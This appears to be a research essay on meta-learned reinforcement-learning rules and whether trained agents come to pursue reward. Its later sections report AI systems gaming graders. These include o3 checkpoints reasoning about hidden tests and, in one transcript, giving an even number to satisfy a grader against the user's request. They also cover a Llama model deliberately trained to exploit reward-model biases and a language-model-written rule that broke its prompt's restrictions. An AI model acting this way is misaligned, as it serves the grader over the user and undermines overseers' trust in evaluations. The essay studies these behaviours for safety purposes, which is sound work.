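With a common setting, PPO's incentive to make a good action more likely drops to zero once the action's probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value. DPO's incentive fades gradually, and it fades fastest for the actions with the highest estimated advantage. When two actions have both doubled in probability, DPO pushes harder on one with a modest advantage than on one with a very large advantage. Lu and colleagues suggest that extreme advantages may come from errors in the value estimate, which would make this a learned form of caution about reward predictions.

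When an action looks bad, the objective favours lowering its probability only to a certain point and raising it again if it falls further, whereas PPO would just stop lowering it. By the formula, that point is about 56% of the old probability for an action one standard deviation worse than average. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that have done badly so far, and its policy has higher entropy than PPO's throughout training. Many hand-designed rules get this effect by adding an entropy bonus to the reward, but here the penalty alone produces it.

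Lu and colleagues also ran the search without starting from PPO. The resulting rule included something like PPO's clipping, but only for negative advantages, and it was much weaker than the rule found by starting from PPO. More training might have made the two rules equally strong.

### Rediscovered or supplied

The five results differ a good deal in how much the designers had already provided.

| Rule | What designers supplied about future reward | What the search added |
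|---|---|---|
| LPG | Rewards and a discount | Value-like predictions and bootstrapping from them |
| DiscoRL | Rewards, an action-value output and advantages | Further predictions, and a way to use all of them |
| DQN loss from random programs | An agent that acts on the highest of its numbers | The formula that makes the numbers predict reward |
| DQNReg | The whole DQN loss | A penalty equivalent to a small cost per step |
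| DPO | Advantages and PPO's penalty | A different limit on how far to act on advantages |

LPG is the best evidence that selection for performance produces reward prediction even when it isn't built in. The evolved DQN loss supports the same conclusion, but only for agents already built to choose actions by their estimates. DiscoRL, the strongest rule, provides little evidence on this question because its designers gave it a value estimate. DPO provides none because its search didn't change how reward is predicted.

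The predictions in all these results help to change the agent. In LPG, the value-like vector influences the next update much as the baseline does in REINFORCE. On the second rung of the ladder, by contrast, the agent itself has to choose actions based on an estimate of the reward they will bring.

### The policy that remains

In many of LPG's training tasks, the agent is a table with one row of action probabilities and one $y$ vector for each state. It learns from reward only while the rule is running, so if an experimenter stopped the rule and then moved the rewarding object, the agent would keep walking to the old place. Its $y$ vectors would still contain information about value, but the action probabilities don't depend on them. Even if the rule had come to predict reward, the agent it trained would no more pursue reward than the two-button agent, which acts from habit.

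DiscoRL's agents are large networks, so a tabular agent is a poor guide to what they contain. They sample actions from the policy output rather than picking the action with the highest $q$. But as in the actor-critic networks of Wang and colleagues, the policy may use value information from layers shared by the policy and $q$ outputs. Only altering that information in a trained agent would show whether it does.

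An agent trained with DQNReg chooses actions by an estimate of reward, less the small penalty, because Co-Reyes and colleagues built it that way. But once its weights are frozen, it also goes back to the old location after the reward moves, because nothing updates the estimates it learned in training. It therefore passes the test for explicit reward pursuit but fails the simpler test for responding to reward.

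The experiments with these rules test whether they train agents that earn more reward and, in some cases, what information the rules rely on. They don't freeze a trained agent and then move the reward elsewhere, or give it a way to get reward without doing the task. The high scores of Disco103's agents are therefore not evidence either way about whether those agents want reward.

There is also little reason to expect the answer to depend on whether a person or a search wrote the rule. REINFORCE produced a habit in the two-button agent and a working learner in the recurrent network trained on swapping arms. A discovered rule could presumably produce either, depending on the network and the tasks.

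## Whether discovered rules still raise reward outside the conditions they were found in

A discovered rule can score well in training because it raises reward in general, or because it exploits something its training environments share. Testing it in new environments can show which. The two-button calculation in the last section included an extreme case of a rule exploiting a shared feature, a built-in push towards the first button. This push raises reward when the first button gives the reward and lowers it when the second button does.

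A rule can also overfit to a short stretch of training. If the outer loop scores agents after only a few updates, it favours rules that raise reward early, even if the agents soon stop improving. LPG had both weaknesses, and researchers tried to fix them one at a time.

### Harder training environments

In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023), Jackson, Jiang and colleagues trained LPG on different sets of small grid worlds and then tested it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Scores rose with the number of grid worlds, but five that Oh and colleagues had designed by hand to involve chance and delayed reward gave better results than 64 random ones. Random grid worlds seldom contain anything like a maze, so a rule can do well on most of them without making its agents explore.

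To find useful levels automatically, Jackson and colleagues trained two agents on each level, one with the learned rule $\eta$ and one with A2C, and compared their final returns $V$:

$$\text{regret}=V(\text{A2C})-V(\eta).$$

The GROOVE method keeps a store of levels with high regret and trains on them again. Choosing the levels with the lowest returns would have filled the store with levels where no agent can earn any reward. Those levels have low regret because A2C, the baseline used to measure regret, fails on them too.

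On Atari, GROOVE beat LPG on 39 games, lost on 17 and tied on one. On new grid worlds, agents trained with LPG fell below 75% of A2C's return almost three times as often as agents trained with GROOVE. Both rules still did worse on Atari than the best hand-designed algorithms.

Choosing levels by regret against the best possible policy worked less well than choosing them by regret against A2C, even though the first method uses more information about each level. It probably selects levels that no algorithm could learn in the time available. The comparison with A2C selects levels that at least one algorithm can learn, so the choice of tasks brought some of what people already knew about RL into the search. A better set of environments made the rule more general without any change to the objective.

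### Early gains at the expense of later ones

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied the second weakness in a simpler setting, where the outer loop only sets the learning rate (the step size) of an ordinary training run. Their explanation is easiest to see in a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Let the loss be

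$$L=\tfrac12x^2+0.0005\,y^2,$$

and suppose training starts at $x=0$ with a loss of 2, all of it from $y$. Each measured slope in the $x$ direction includes random noise with variance 1. A large learning rate moves quickly along the floor but also makes $x$ bounce between the sides.

| Learning rate | Average loss after 20 steps | Average loss after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 throughout | 2.01 | 1.23 |
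| 0.5 throughout | 2.13 | 0.18 |
| 0.5, then 0.05 for the last 100 steps | – | 0.03 |

An outer loop that minimized the loss after 20 steps would choose the small rate and end with about forty times the loss of the best schedule in the table. Wu and colleagues call this short-horizon bias. In their own example, with 1,000 dimensions and 250 steps, a schedule chosen to minimize the final loss ended at a loss of 4.25, while one that minimized the loss one step ahead ended at 63.86. On a small image-recognition network, they compared a schedule chosen for the loss after 100 steps with one chosen for the loss after 20,000 steps. By step 20,000, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with the first schedule.

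The bias arises only when there is noise and the loss is steeper in some directions than in others. Without noise, looking one step ahead is optimal on a quadratic loss. RL is noisy, and it adds another conflict between early and late results, because exploring lowers reward now and raises it later.

LPG's outer loop was exposed to this bias because it couldn't backpropagate through an agent's whole lifetime. One implementation adjusts the rule after every five updates of the agent, far fewer than an agent receives in its lifetime. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the rule the fraction of training completed and the total length of training as inputs. They also replaced the meta-gradient with evolution strategies, which score the agent at the end of its lifetime.

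The time-aware LPG outperformed the original at every training length tested. On a task with sparse rewards, it reached its best performance in an eighth of the steps. Agents on longer training schedules usually earned less at any given step than agents on shorter ones, but they finished with higher reward. The rule had learned to give up early reward for a better final policy. Only the rule received information about time, so the agents didn't need any foresight for this.

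The 2024 work also made the drift function behind DPO time-aware, training it on a single game, MinAtar's Space Invaders. It beat both PPO and the version that isn't time-aware on a wide range of other games and simulated robots, though with only three training runs per task. It often overtook PPO only near the end of training. Early in training, the function behaves much like the version that isn't time-aware and keeps the agent exploring. By the end, it discourages good actions from gaining probability too fast, and the agent's behavior settles.

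When Jackson and colleagues trained the time-aware LPG with truncated meta-gradients instead of evolution strategies, it earned less reward at every training length and followed nearly the same schedule regardless of length. Short-horizon bias would produce this result, but the two methods differ in more than their horizons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the horizon's effect. A time-aware rule also depends on being given the correct training length. If training continued past the announced end, the agents would presumably have stopped exploring too soon.

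### Which searches find general rules

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared different ways of learning the same part of an algorithm. They tested neural rules trained from scratch, copies of those rules in new networks, copies written as short formulas, and code proposed by a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The learned parts were a drift function, LPG, and several optimizers, which turn gradients into weight changes. They trained most of the rules on the simulated robot Ant or on four MinAtar games, then tested them in environments not used in training.

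| Search | Results in unseen environments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained from scratch | Variable, but the only method that coped with many inputs | Many training runs, and the rule is hard to read |
| Copy in a network of the same size | Sometimes better than the original | No extra environment steps |
| Copy in a smaller network | Smaller gains and bigger losses | No extra environment steps |
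| Copy as a formula | Rarely better, and poor with more than a few inputs | No extra environment steps, but the search can be slow |
| Code from a language model | Often the best with few inputs | Few training runs, but needs a good starting algorithm and tuning in each new environment |

The trade-off is clearest for the drift function. The language model's versions did significantly worse than the neural ones in the training environments, but better than all the neural ones elsewhere. Goldie and colleagues attribute this to how close the language model's versions stayed to PPO, the algorithm they started from. Researchers have used PPO on many tasks, so a small change to it keeps much of that generality, whereas a network trained on one robot was fitted only to that robot.

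The function o3-mini proposed for Ant penalizes a good action, one with advantage $A>0$, by

$$f=A\,\big(\max(0,\ \ln\rho-0.2)\big)^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The penalty starts at $\rho=1.22$, almost exactly where PPO cuts off the incentive to raise the action's probability. But this penalty is too weak to cut it off. By the formula, the incentive never falls below 40% of its full strength. For a bad action, the mirror-image penalty reverses the incentive once the probability falls below about 60% of its old value, much as DPO does at 56%. Two very different searches therefore arrived at a similar asymmetry. This might mean that the asymmetry is useful in general, or just that o3-mini had read about DPO, since its instructions asked it to draw on the literature. Its function scored 0.975 in training, compared with 0.970 for PPO itself.

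The language model, o3-mini, did much worse with an optimizer called OPEN, which has about 20 inputs, including the age of the training run and how inactive each neuron is. For the version without memory, it couldn't turn the extra inputs into a working rule, and many of its proposals crashed. For the version with memory, its best proposal beat the neural optimizer in unseen environments, but was very close to Adam, the standard optimizer it started from. o3-mini couldn't be used with LPG because no hand-designed algorithm of the same form exists to start from.

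Two features of the comparison limit what we can conclude from it about transfer. Each search ran only once per rule and training set, so luck in the search could explain some of the differences. The language model's optimizers also used a learning rate tuned separately for each test environment, so some of their apparent generality came from tuning in environments that were supposed to be new.

### Disco103 among other learners

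The tests so far involve one agent in an environment that doesn't learn. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, a new preprint, puts agents trained by Disco103 alongside partners that are also learning, and compares them with agents trained by MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams.

A rising team score doesn't show which member improved. Let $J_{11}$ be the score when both the agent and its partner have trained, $J_{00}$ when neither has, $J_{10}$ when only the agent has and $J_{01}$ when only the partner has. Then

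$$J_{11}-J_{00}=(J_{10}-J_{00})+(J_{01}-J_{00})+(J_{11}-J_{10}-J_{01}+J_{00}).$$

The terms on the right are the agent's contribution, its partner's, and the part that appears only when the two trained policies play together.

In a navigation task where each agent has to reach its own goal, the Disco103 team's return rose by 1.07 over about 131,000 steps, which an ordinary learning curve would show as steady progress. The agent's own contribution fell by 0.12, meaning that with an untrained partner it did slightly worse than an untrained agent would. The other two terms therefore add up to about 1.19.

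The result changed when training ran eight times longer. After a million steps, Disco103's team return was 1.83, compared with 1.74 for MAPPO, and it also earned a higher return with ten partners it hadn't trained with. But with those partners, Disco103's agents got everyone to their goals in 46% of episodes, while MAPPO's did so in 95%. The return evidently also credits getting close to a goal, so comparing returns alone would have hidden this difference.

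In Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score by delivering soup. The preprint reports that Disco103's agents had a return of 9.96 with ten unfamiliar partners, while MAPPO's agents had 2.99, down from 18.49 with their own partners. MAPPO's agents had apparently settled on fixed routines that didn't work with anyone else. They and their new partners collided or blocked each other 28% of the time, compared with 13% for Disco103.

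The preprint also gives each method's change since the start of training, so we can work out how well untrained agents would have done.

| Partners | Untrained agent | After MAPPO | After Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten unfamiliar partners | about 13 | 2.99 | 9.96 |
| The two scripted partners among them | about 63 | 11.5 | 47.2 |

Both methods made agents worse with unfamiliar partners than they had been before any training. Two of the ten partners were cooks scripted to make soup, and they seem to account for nearly all of the return. A score of 47.2 with those two contributes 9.4 of the 9.96 average across all ten. So the test mostly measured how little an agent got in the way of a competent cook. In a separate set of Overcooked runs in the same preprint, teams trained by the unmodified Disco103 rule scored only 0.26, so its agents may have been flexible partly because they had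 learned so little.

Disco103 looks bad in navigation and good in Overcooked because the two results use different baselines. The navigation result compares the agent with its untrained self, and Disco103 did worse because it learned slowly and its partner made up for it. In Overcooked, Disco103 also did worse than untrained agents, but the result compares it with MAPPO, whose agents lost even more reward. The longer navigation runs are better evidence that the rule can raise reward alongside a learning partner. But Disco103 lost to MAPPO in all 24 paired runs on three simpler multi-agent tasks, so its strong results on single-agent games don't necessarily extend to multi-agent tasks.

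### Rules that steer an opponent's learning

A search can also train a rule for such conditions from the start. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for games in which the players' interests partly conflict. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get three points each per round, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets five and the cooperator gets none. Ordinary learners often end up defecting on each other. Opponent shaping means updating one's own policy to steer the other player's learning in a useful direction, for instance by making cooperation more rewarding for them.

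Earlier methods often needed the opponent's parameters, policy or rewards. The discovered rule, DUOS, uses only its own agent's experience and payoffs. After each match, it adjusts the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation based on how often that situation came up, what the opponent did there and how much reward the agent received. The five situations are the opening move and the four possible results of the previous round.

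The outer loop scores the agent over a lifetime of 100 matches. It adds noise to the rule's adjustments and reinforces those that led to more reward later, as REINFORCE does with actions. This avoids computing a meta-gradient through two learners at once, since that gradient can grow out of control. Initially, 40% of training is against copies of the same rule, 40% against a simple learner, and 20% against opponents that nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect. In later rounds, the experimenters train new opponents to exploit the current rule and add them to the mix.

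Lee and colleagues report that DUOS had the highest average score across five games in a tournament against established shaping methods, including some that could see their opponents' policies or parameters. They also applied the rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma to Chicken and Stag Hunt without retraining it. These games are fairly similar to the prisoner's dilemma, because all three have two players, two actions and the same five situations.

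The rule's cooperation with itself is weaker evidence of what selection for reward produces than its behaviour against the simple learner. In self-play, the outer loop scored each agent by the average of both players' returns, which directly favours outcomes that are good for both. Against the simple learner, it scored only the agent's own return, so any shaping there had to arise because it raised that return.

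DUOS also shows how a rule can produce behavior that looks strategic while the policy it adjusts stays very simple. In each match of the prisoner's dilemma, the policy is just five probabilities, with no estimate of reward and no model of the opponent. The strategic-looking behavior comes from the rule, which changes those probabilities between matches. Once the rule stops running, they stay fixed, like the action probabilities of LPG's tabular agents.

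### What transfer is evidence of

When a rule trained on grid worlds improves agents on Atari, the best explanation is that it captures something general about raising reward, since it can't have stored the right moves for games it wasn't trained on. This helps predict what the rule will do in a new environment, although the results with learning partners suggest that it may be general in some respects and narrow in others.

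Transfer scores measure how widely a rule works, but they don't show whether its agents want reward. REINFORCE is very general, and the two-button agent still learned only a habit. Conversely, a rule could work for only one kind of recurrent network on one set of changing tasks, yet produce an agent that follows reward.

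## Whether the precedent extends to language models and to designers that reason

Meta-gradients and evolution keep whatever changes improve a score, without considering what kind of agent those changes will produce. People who design learning algorithms can consider this, and language models now do some of the design work too. A designer that reasons might build a reward-maximizer on purpose, or might see a reason not to. Language models also differ from most of the networks discussed so far because they learn a great deal about reward from text before anyone trains them with rewards.

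### Researchers as an outer loop

Researchers choose between learning algorithms largely by how much reward the resulting agents collect, so the field is itself a kind of outer loop. According to one argument from 2023, trained policies needn't pursue reward, but researchers are trying to build systems that maximize a reward function. They want methods that get high scores across many domains, not just on one Atari game, since a programmer could write a bot for that by hand. If so, the kind of agent an algorithm produces might depend on how hard its developers were trying to build a general maximizer.

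This argument came with a prediction about an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse on randomly generated mazes in which the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The prediction is that a mouse trained with Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains a policy inside that model, should look more like a cheese maximizer. The reasoning is that Dreamer's developers worked hard to make it effective, whereas Langosco and colleagues only needed an algorithm good enough to produce policies they could study.

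There doesn't seem to be a published test of this, and there is some reason to doubt it. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward. A stronger algorithm might find shorter routes, but its training data would still not favor one aim over the other. Dreamer learns to predict reward, but it learns from the same mazes, so it might come to expect reward in the corner. The mouse would then take an efficient route to the wrong place. If it went to the cheese instead, that would show how Dreamer's networks happen to generalize, not that the developers' ambition was the cause.

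Changing the training levels has a clearer effect. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin at the end of each level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agents still ran to the end. The more often the coin had been in a random place during training, the less often they made this mistake. Shah and colleagues repeated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a little variety in the coin's position can be enough to prevent the mistake. An agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

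Turner agrees that researchers apply selection pressure, and considered a bet about Dreamer, but thinks the pressure is probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. A rough calculation supports this. Choosing the best of 1,000 algorithms conveys at most ten bits of information, which can't specify much about what an agent pursues. But researchers also write the algorithms, and can put in far more than ten bits that way, as they did when they designed Dreamer to predict reward.

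### Language models that write learning algorithms

A language model can make the same kind of decision. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write complete update rules as code. In the prompt, the researchers asked for an algorithm that would improve long-horizon performance, "measured by cumulative environment reward over episodes", and ruled out most standard methods, including temporal-difference learning and policy gradients, in the hope of getting something new.

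Each candidate rule trained agents on five tasks, five times each, and its score depended only on the highest returns they reached. The language model received the scores and error messages of earlier rules, then rewrote one major part of a rule or combined two rules. Each generation took about 30 hours on four processors. After ten generations, GPT-5.2's best rules scored between 0.65 and 0.69 out of 1, and Claude's scored between 0.37 and 0.47, so only two rules, both by GPT-5.2, went on to the final tests.

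Both of these rules learn to predict reward, and both plan with the predictions. The first, CG-FPD, imagines many short sequences of actions from the agent's current state and gives each a score:

$$S=\sum_t\big[\gamma_t\,\hat r_t+\lambda_s(1-\hat d_t)\big]-\lambda_c C.$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $\hat d_t$ is the predicted chance that the episode ends, and $C$ penalizes inconsistent predictions. The rule then averages the first actions of the sequences, with weights proportional to $e^{S/\tau}$, and trains the policy to copy the result. If two sequences score 2 and 1, the better one gets 73% of the weight at $\tau=1$ and 98% at $\tau=0.25$.

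All this planning happens only during training. The finished agent is an ordinary network that maps a state to an action, which is the amortization Gwern described. The second rule, DF-CWP-CP, also plans only during training, but it adjusts the policy directly by backpropagating through the imagined steps.

| Task | PPO | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −128 | −106 | −109 |
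| Acrobot | −64 | −91 | −79 |
| Swimmer (not used in the search) | 95 | 248 | 220 |
| Walker2d (not used in the search) | 3,163 | 1,604 | 1,298 |

These results come from the best point in each training run, and the evolved rules often did worse later in the same run. The results also came after a separate round of tuning.

Neither planner maximizes the task's reward exactly. CG-FPD adds a bonus for every step on which the episode is unlikely to end. That makes sense when an episode ends because a robot has fallen over, but in MountainCar and Acrobot it ends when the agent succeeds, so the bonus discourages success. CG-FPD still beat PPO on MountainCar, so other terms presumably outweighed the bonus. DF-CWP-CP compresses its predictions so that, with full confidence and no risk of the episode ending, a reward of 3 counts only about 1.3 times as much as a reward of 1. It also adds a bonus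 for actions that affect the outcome. GPT-5.2 thus gave its planners something like the substitute rewards of the optimal reward problem.

Sygkounas and colleagues also tried adding a longer-range estimate of reward to CG-FPD's planner. This made results more consistent but lowered the peak score on all three tasks they list, for example from 241 to 195 on a simulated moon landing. A better-informed estimate might have helped.

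GPT-5.2 chose training procedures that represent reward, but it had no chance to choose an agent that pursues reward. The experimenters had fixed the policy as a small network with no memory and no reward input, and told GPT-5.2 not to change it. CG-FPD's reward predictor uses the policy network's internal features, so the policy probably carries some information about reward. But if the reward moved after training, the policy would still go to the old location.

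The winning rule also violated the prompt's restrictions. The prompt had ruled out "cross-entropy methods", but CG-FPD refines its plans with the cross-entropy method, which samples plans, keeps the best ones and samples again near those. The prompt had also ruled out imitation learning, and CG-FPD comes close to that by training a policy to copy a planner. The score measured only return, so it didn't penalize candidates for violating the restrictions. A language model can read restrictions, unlike a meta-gradient, but that didn't ensure compliance here.

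Sygkounas and colleagues say that the discovered rules recombine existing mechanisms, which is consistent with o3-mini staying close to PPO in the comparison by Goldie and colleagues. Language models are trained on text about how people solve these problems, so when one writes a rule that predicts reward, this is much weaker evidence that selection favours such rules than LPG's rediscovery of value-like predictions from scratch.

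Language models have also begun to search for ways to train other language models. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes POISE, which proposes algorithms, tests them and keeps an archive of the results for later proposals to draw on. It started from GRPO, which has a model answer the same question $K$ times and compares each answer's reward $R^{(k)}$ with the average:

$$\hat A^{(k)}=R^{(k)}-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}R^{(j)}.$$

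If one answer in four is right, subtracting the group's average reward gives it 0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25. This makes GRPO close to REINFORCE with that average as the baseline. After 64 candidates, POISE had found changes to GRPO that substantially improved mathematical reasoning. But knowing that a model was trained with a better version of GRPO doesn't let us infer what it will pursue, any more than knowing it was trained with REINFORCE would.

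*Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) comes closer to a designer that builds an optimizer on purpose. A language model writes the code for a search mechanism and inserts it into another research loop while that loop is running. The mechanism's only function is to search for better results. Because people can read its code, they can check what it optimizes more easily than they could with a trained network.

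### Language models trained over several attempts

Meta-RL can also be applied directly to a language model. The set-up is much like *RL²*, except that the memory is text and the network starts out knowing a lot. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a model with four billion parameters up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a note on what had gone wrong and tried again with its notes and the record of earlier attempts in front of it. Training maximized

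$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{2}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,n}\,G^{(n)}\Big],$$

where $G^{(n)}$ is the return of attempt $n$, counting from zero, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, usually 0.6, makes success on later attempts count for less. The table compares this with the strongest ordinary RL method they tried. It gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts.

| Task | Ordinary RL, first | Ordinary RL, within three | Meta-RL, first | Meta-RL, within three |
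|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, the meta-trained model did worse than the ordinary model at first and better later. The objective makes this tradeoff worthwhile. If a solved game of MineSweeper is worth one point, the meta-trained model scores 0.60 with a discount factor of 0.6, compared with 0.54 for the ordinary model. With a discount factor below about 0.36, the ordinary model would score higher.

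The improvement extended to unfamiliar household tasks in a text-based simulation. Neither model had trained on tasks that involve cooling an object or placing two objects. The meta-trained model completed 81.0% of the cooling tasks, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary model, and 50.2% of the two-object tasks, compared with 36.0%.

Much of the learning depended on the notes. Without them, success on Sokoban fell from 55.9% to 34.8%. Keeping the notes but dropping the full record raised success on MineSweeper from 74.4% to 80.5%. This inner learner is unusual because people can read part of what it has learned, though the notes may not contain everything that affects the next attempt.

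Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested transfer to entirely different games. Their method, ORBIT, trains a model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with three attempts at each task. They tested the model on a maze, of which it could see only a small part at a time, and on Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence. The table gives an eight-billion-parameter model's success rate on the third attempt.

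| Game | Before training | Ordinary RL | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

A larger model trained with ORBIT matched GPT-5.2 on these games. In one maze, without being asked to write notes, the trained model reviewed its two failed routes in its reasoning and then took a third. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to explore. But ordinary RL seems to produce much of the same exploration. After a failed first attempt, the untrained model visited 1.64 new states on its second, the ordinary RL model 4.11 and the ORBIT model 4.69.

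The two projects extend the precedent of *RL²* to language models, because an outer loop that scores several attempts together improves learning within the context. They are weaker evidence that the models learn from reward, because the models could also improve by using other information. In a maze, a model can remember which corridors were dead ends, and in Mastermind, it can use the feedback on each guess to reason about the sequence. To test whether a model uses reward in the maze, a tester could leave the maze as it is and announce success at a different square. If the model went back to that square on its next attempt, it would be following the announcement and not just its map.

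### A model built to please reward models

People have also trained a language model to pursue what reward models favour. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt an earlier model of this kind by Marks and colleagues. They first trained Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, on invented documents. The documents described 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or write numbers with needless decimal places.

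Next they sampled several answers to each of many ordinary prompts and scored every answer by how many of the biases it exploited. They trained the model on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. Five of the biases never came up in this second stage, so the model had read about them but had never been rewarded for exploiting them.

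After training, Llama also exploited these five more often. A version trained only to copy high-scoring answers generalized less well. The result resembles the small model of REINFORCE, in which an agent trained on ten tasks came to rely mainly on the feature they shared, "reward will follow". With 46 biases instead of ten tasks, that feature would supply 46/47, or 98%, of the score for each trained bias, and would give a new bias almost the same score. Llama was trained with DPO rather than REINFORCE, so the number is only illustrative. But Llama meets the small model's main assumption, that the agent can predict reward before training begins, because it had read the documents.

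Sheshadri and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model that appeared both when it exploited different biases and when it read the documents about them. This suggests that one learned concept connects the behaviours. But the same pattern also responds to chemistry terms, and they didn't suppress it to see whether the behaviour changed.

Some readers took the original model as a counterexample to Turner's essay, since nobody had instructed it to maximize reward. One answer is that the essay covers a narrower class of algorithms than people remember. Another is that the model behaves much like one that follows odd instructions, except that it has memorized them. Either way, people wrote the documents and chose the scoring so that this objective would emerge. The model shows that training can attach many separate behaviours to an idea of what gets rewarded, but not how often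 that happens when nobody is aiming for it. It also still answers the question, though with some unwanted decimals, so it hasn't had to give up the task to score well with the reward model.

### Reasoning about graders after ordinary training

The evidence that ordinary RL can have this effect comes mainly from OpenAI's models. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post for OpenAI, uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone scores or oversees a task, rather than about the task itself. It reports that metagaming increased during capabilities training of o3 and newer models. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn described models that look for files with names like "grader.py" and reason about what the grader requires.

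A model can reason about a grader without working for its approval. The critical essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* casts doubt on whether the published transcripts show what they are supposed to. In one of them, o3 is answering a question from a dataset about situational awareness, so some thought about its situation is unsurprising. The original post's authors reply that successful reward hacking stayed very rare in training over the period studied, and that they had already said metagaming "does not in itself cause harm".

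How often models reason about grading also depends a lot on the task. In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, only one of about a hundred variants of a test environment led to extensive reasoning about grading, and that one asked for a convincing phishing email. Models seem to reason about hidden tests a lot when fixing bugs, but very little on simple coding tasks.

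Changing what a model believes about its grader is more informative than reading its reasoning, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues did this for coding style as well as for the broken promises in their main example. They trained copies of a model on documents in which, for instance, the grader preferred one way of writing a loop and users preferred another, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. As o3's capabilities training went on, its checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preference. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers, with no grader, the checkpoints' choices changed little. If training had made the model more responsive to anyone's preferences, both kinds of conflict should have shown a similar increase.

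Before the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise in nearly 87% of cases, so believing that the grader wanted the task done changed little. The rate fell to 9% when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. But the documents may also have made honesty more salient in general, since in the earlier checkpoint both sets lowered the rate well below its starting point.

One transcript from the late checkpoint fits Turner's definition of a reward optimizer almost exactly. The user asks for an odd number, but a block of data attached to the prompt shows that a grader rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number. It chose reward over completing the task. But Turner's definition requires an agent to do this reliably, and Højmark and colleagues say they picked their transcripts for effect. Across their targeted tests, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader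 in 39% to 42% of cases.

Training a model to cheat has a stronger effect. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to game its tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model's by 86. Because people trained the second model to cheat, it is closer to the hidden-objectives model than to a model produced by ordinary RL. Still, the result suggests that a model which learns to exploit one kind of grader may start to pay more attention to other kinds.

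All the o3 checkpoints came from a single training run, before any safety training. It's unclear how much safety training would help. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports explicit reasoning about reward in environments that one published method would use for alignment training, though not in the ones OpenAI used. If a model is already thinking about reward when alignment training begins, it might learn what the new grader rewards without changing its aims.

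These findings are consistent with pretraining supplying thoughts about reward early enough for RL to reinforce them, a possibility Turner later admitted overlooking. A language model can think "the hidden tests probably check this" from the start of RL, whereas a bandit network had to learn from experience to follow the number it received as input. The precedents from small networks may therefore lead us to underestimate how easily RL makes a language model attend to reward, but they may also lead us to overestimate it, because a pretrained model also knows what users want and RL can reinforce that too.

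### Designers that can foresee the cost

A designer that reasons can also think about what happens after training. Suppose one agent works for the grader's approval and scores 90% in training, while another just tries to do the task and scores 88%. An outer loop that selects only on training score keeps the first. Now suppose that, in use, the grader can be fooled on a fraction $q$ of tasks, and the first agent fools it whenever it can. That agent then completes only $90(1-q)\%$ of the tasks, so the second is better when $q$ exceeds about 2.2%. A designer that expects a flawed grader therefore has a reason to choose the second agent despite its lower training score.

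People already make choices of this kind. Lin and colleagues ignored the games' own reward signals and counted only completed tasks, partly to prevent reward hacking. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) revisits the mouse and the cheese with a training method that aims to minimize the agent's largest shortfall on any level. If the cheese is out of the corner in one maze in a thousand, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses only about 0.1% of its average reward. But its largest shortfall is the entire reward, so training to minimize that shortfall strongly favors correcting the behavior. To choose this measure, someone had to anticipate the failure. The same paper traces the idea of such a maze to a suggestion Hubinger made in 2019, before anyone had built it.

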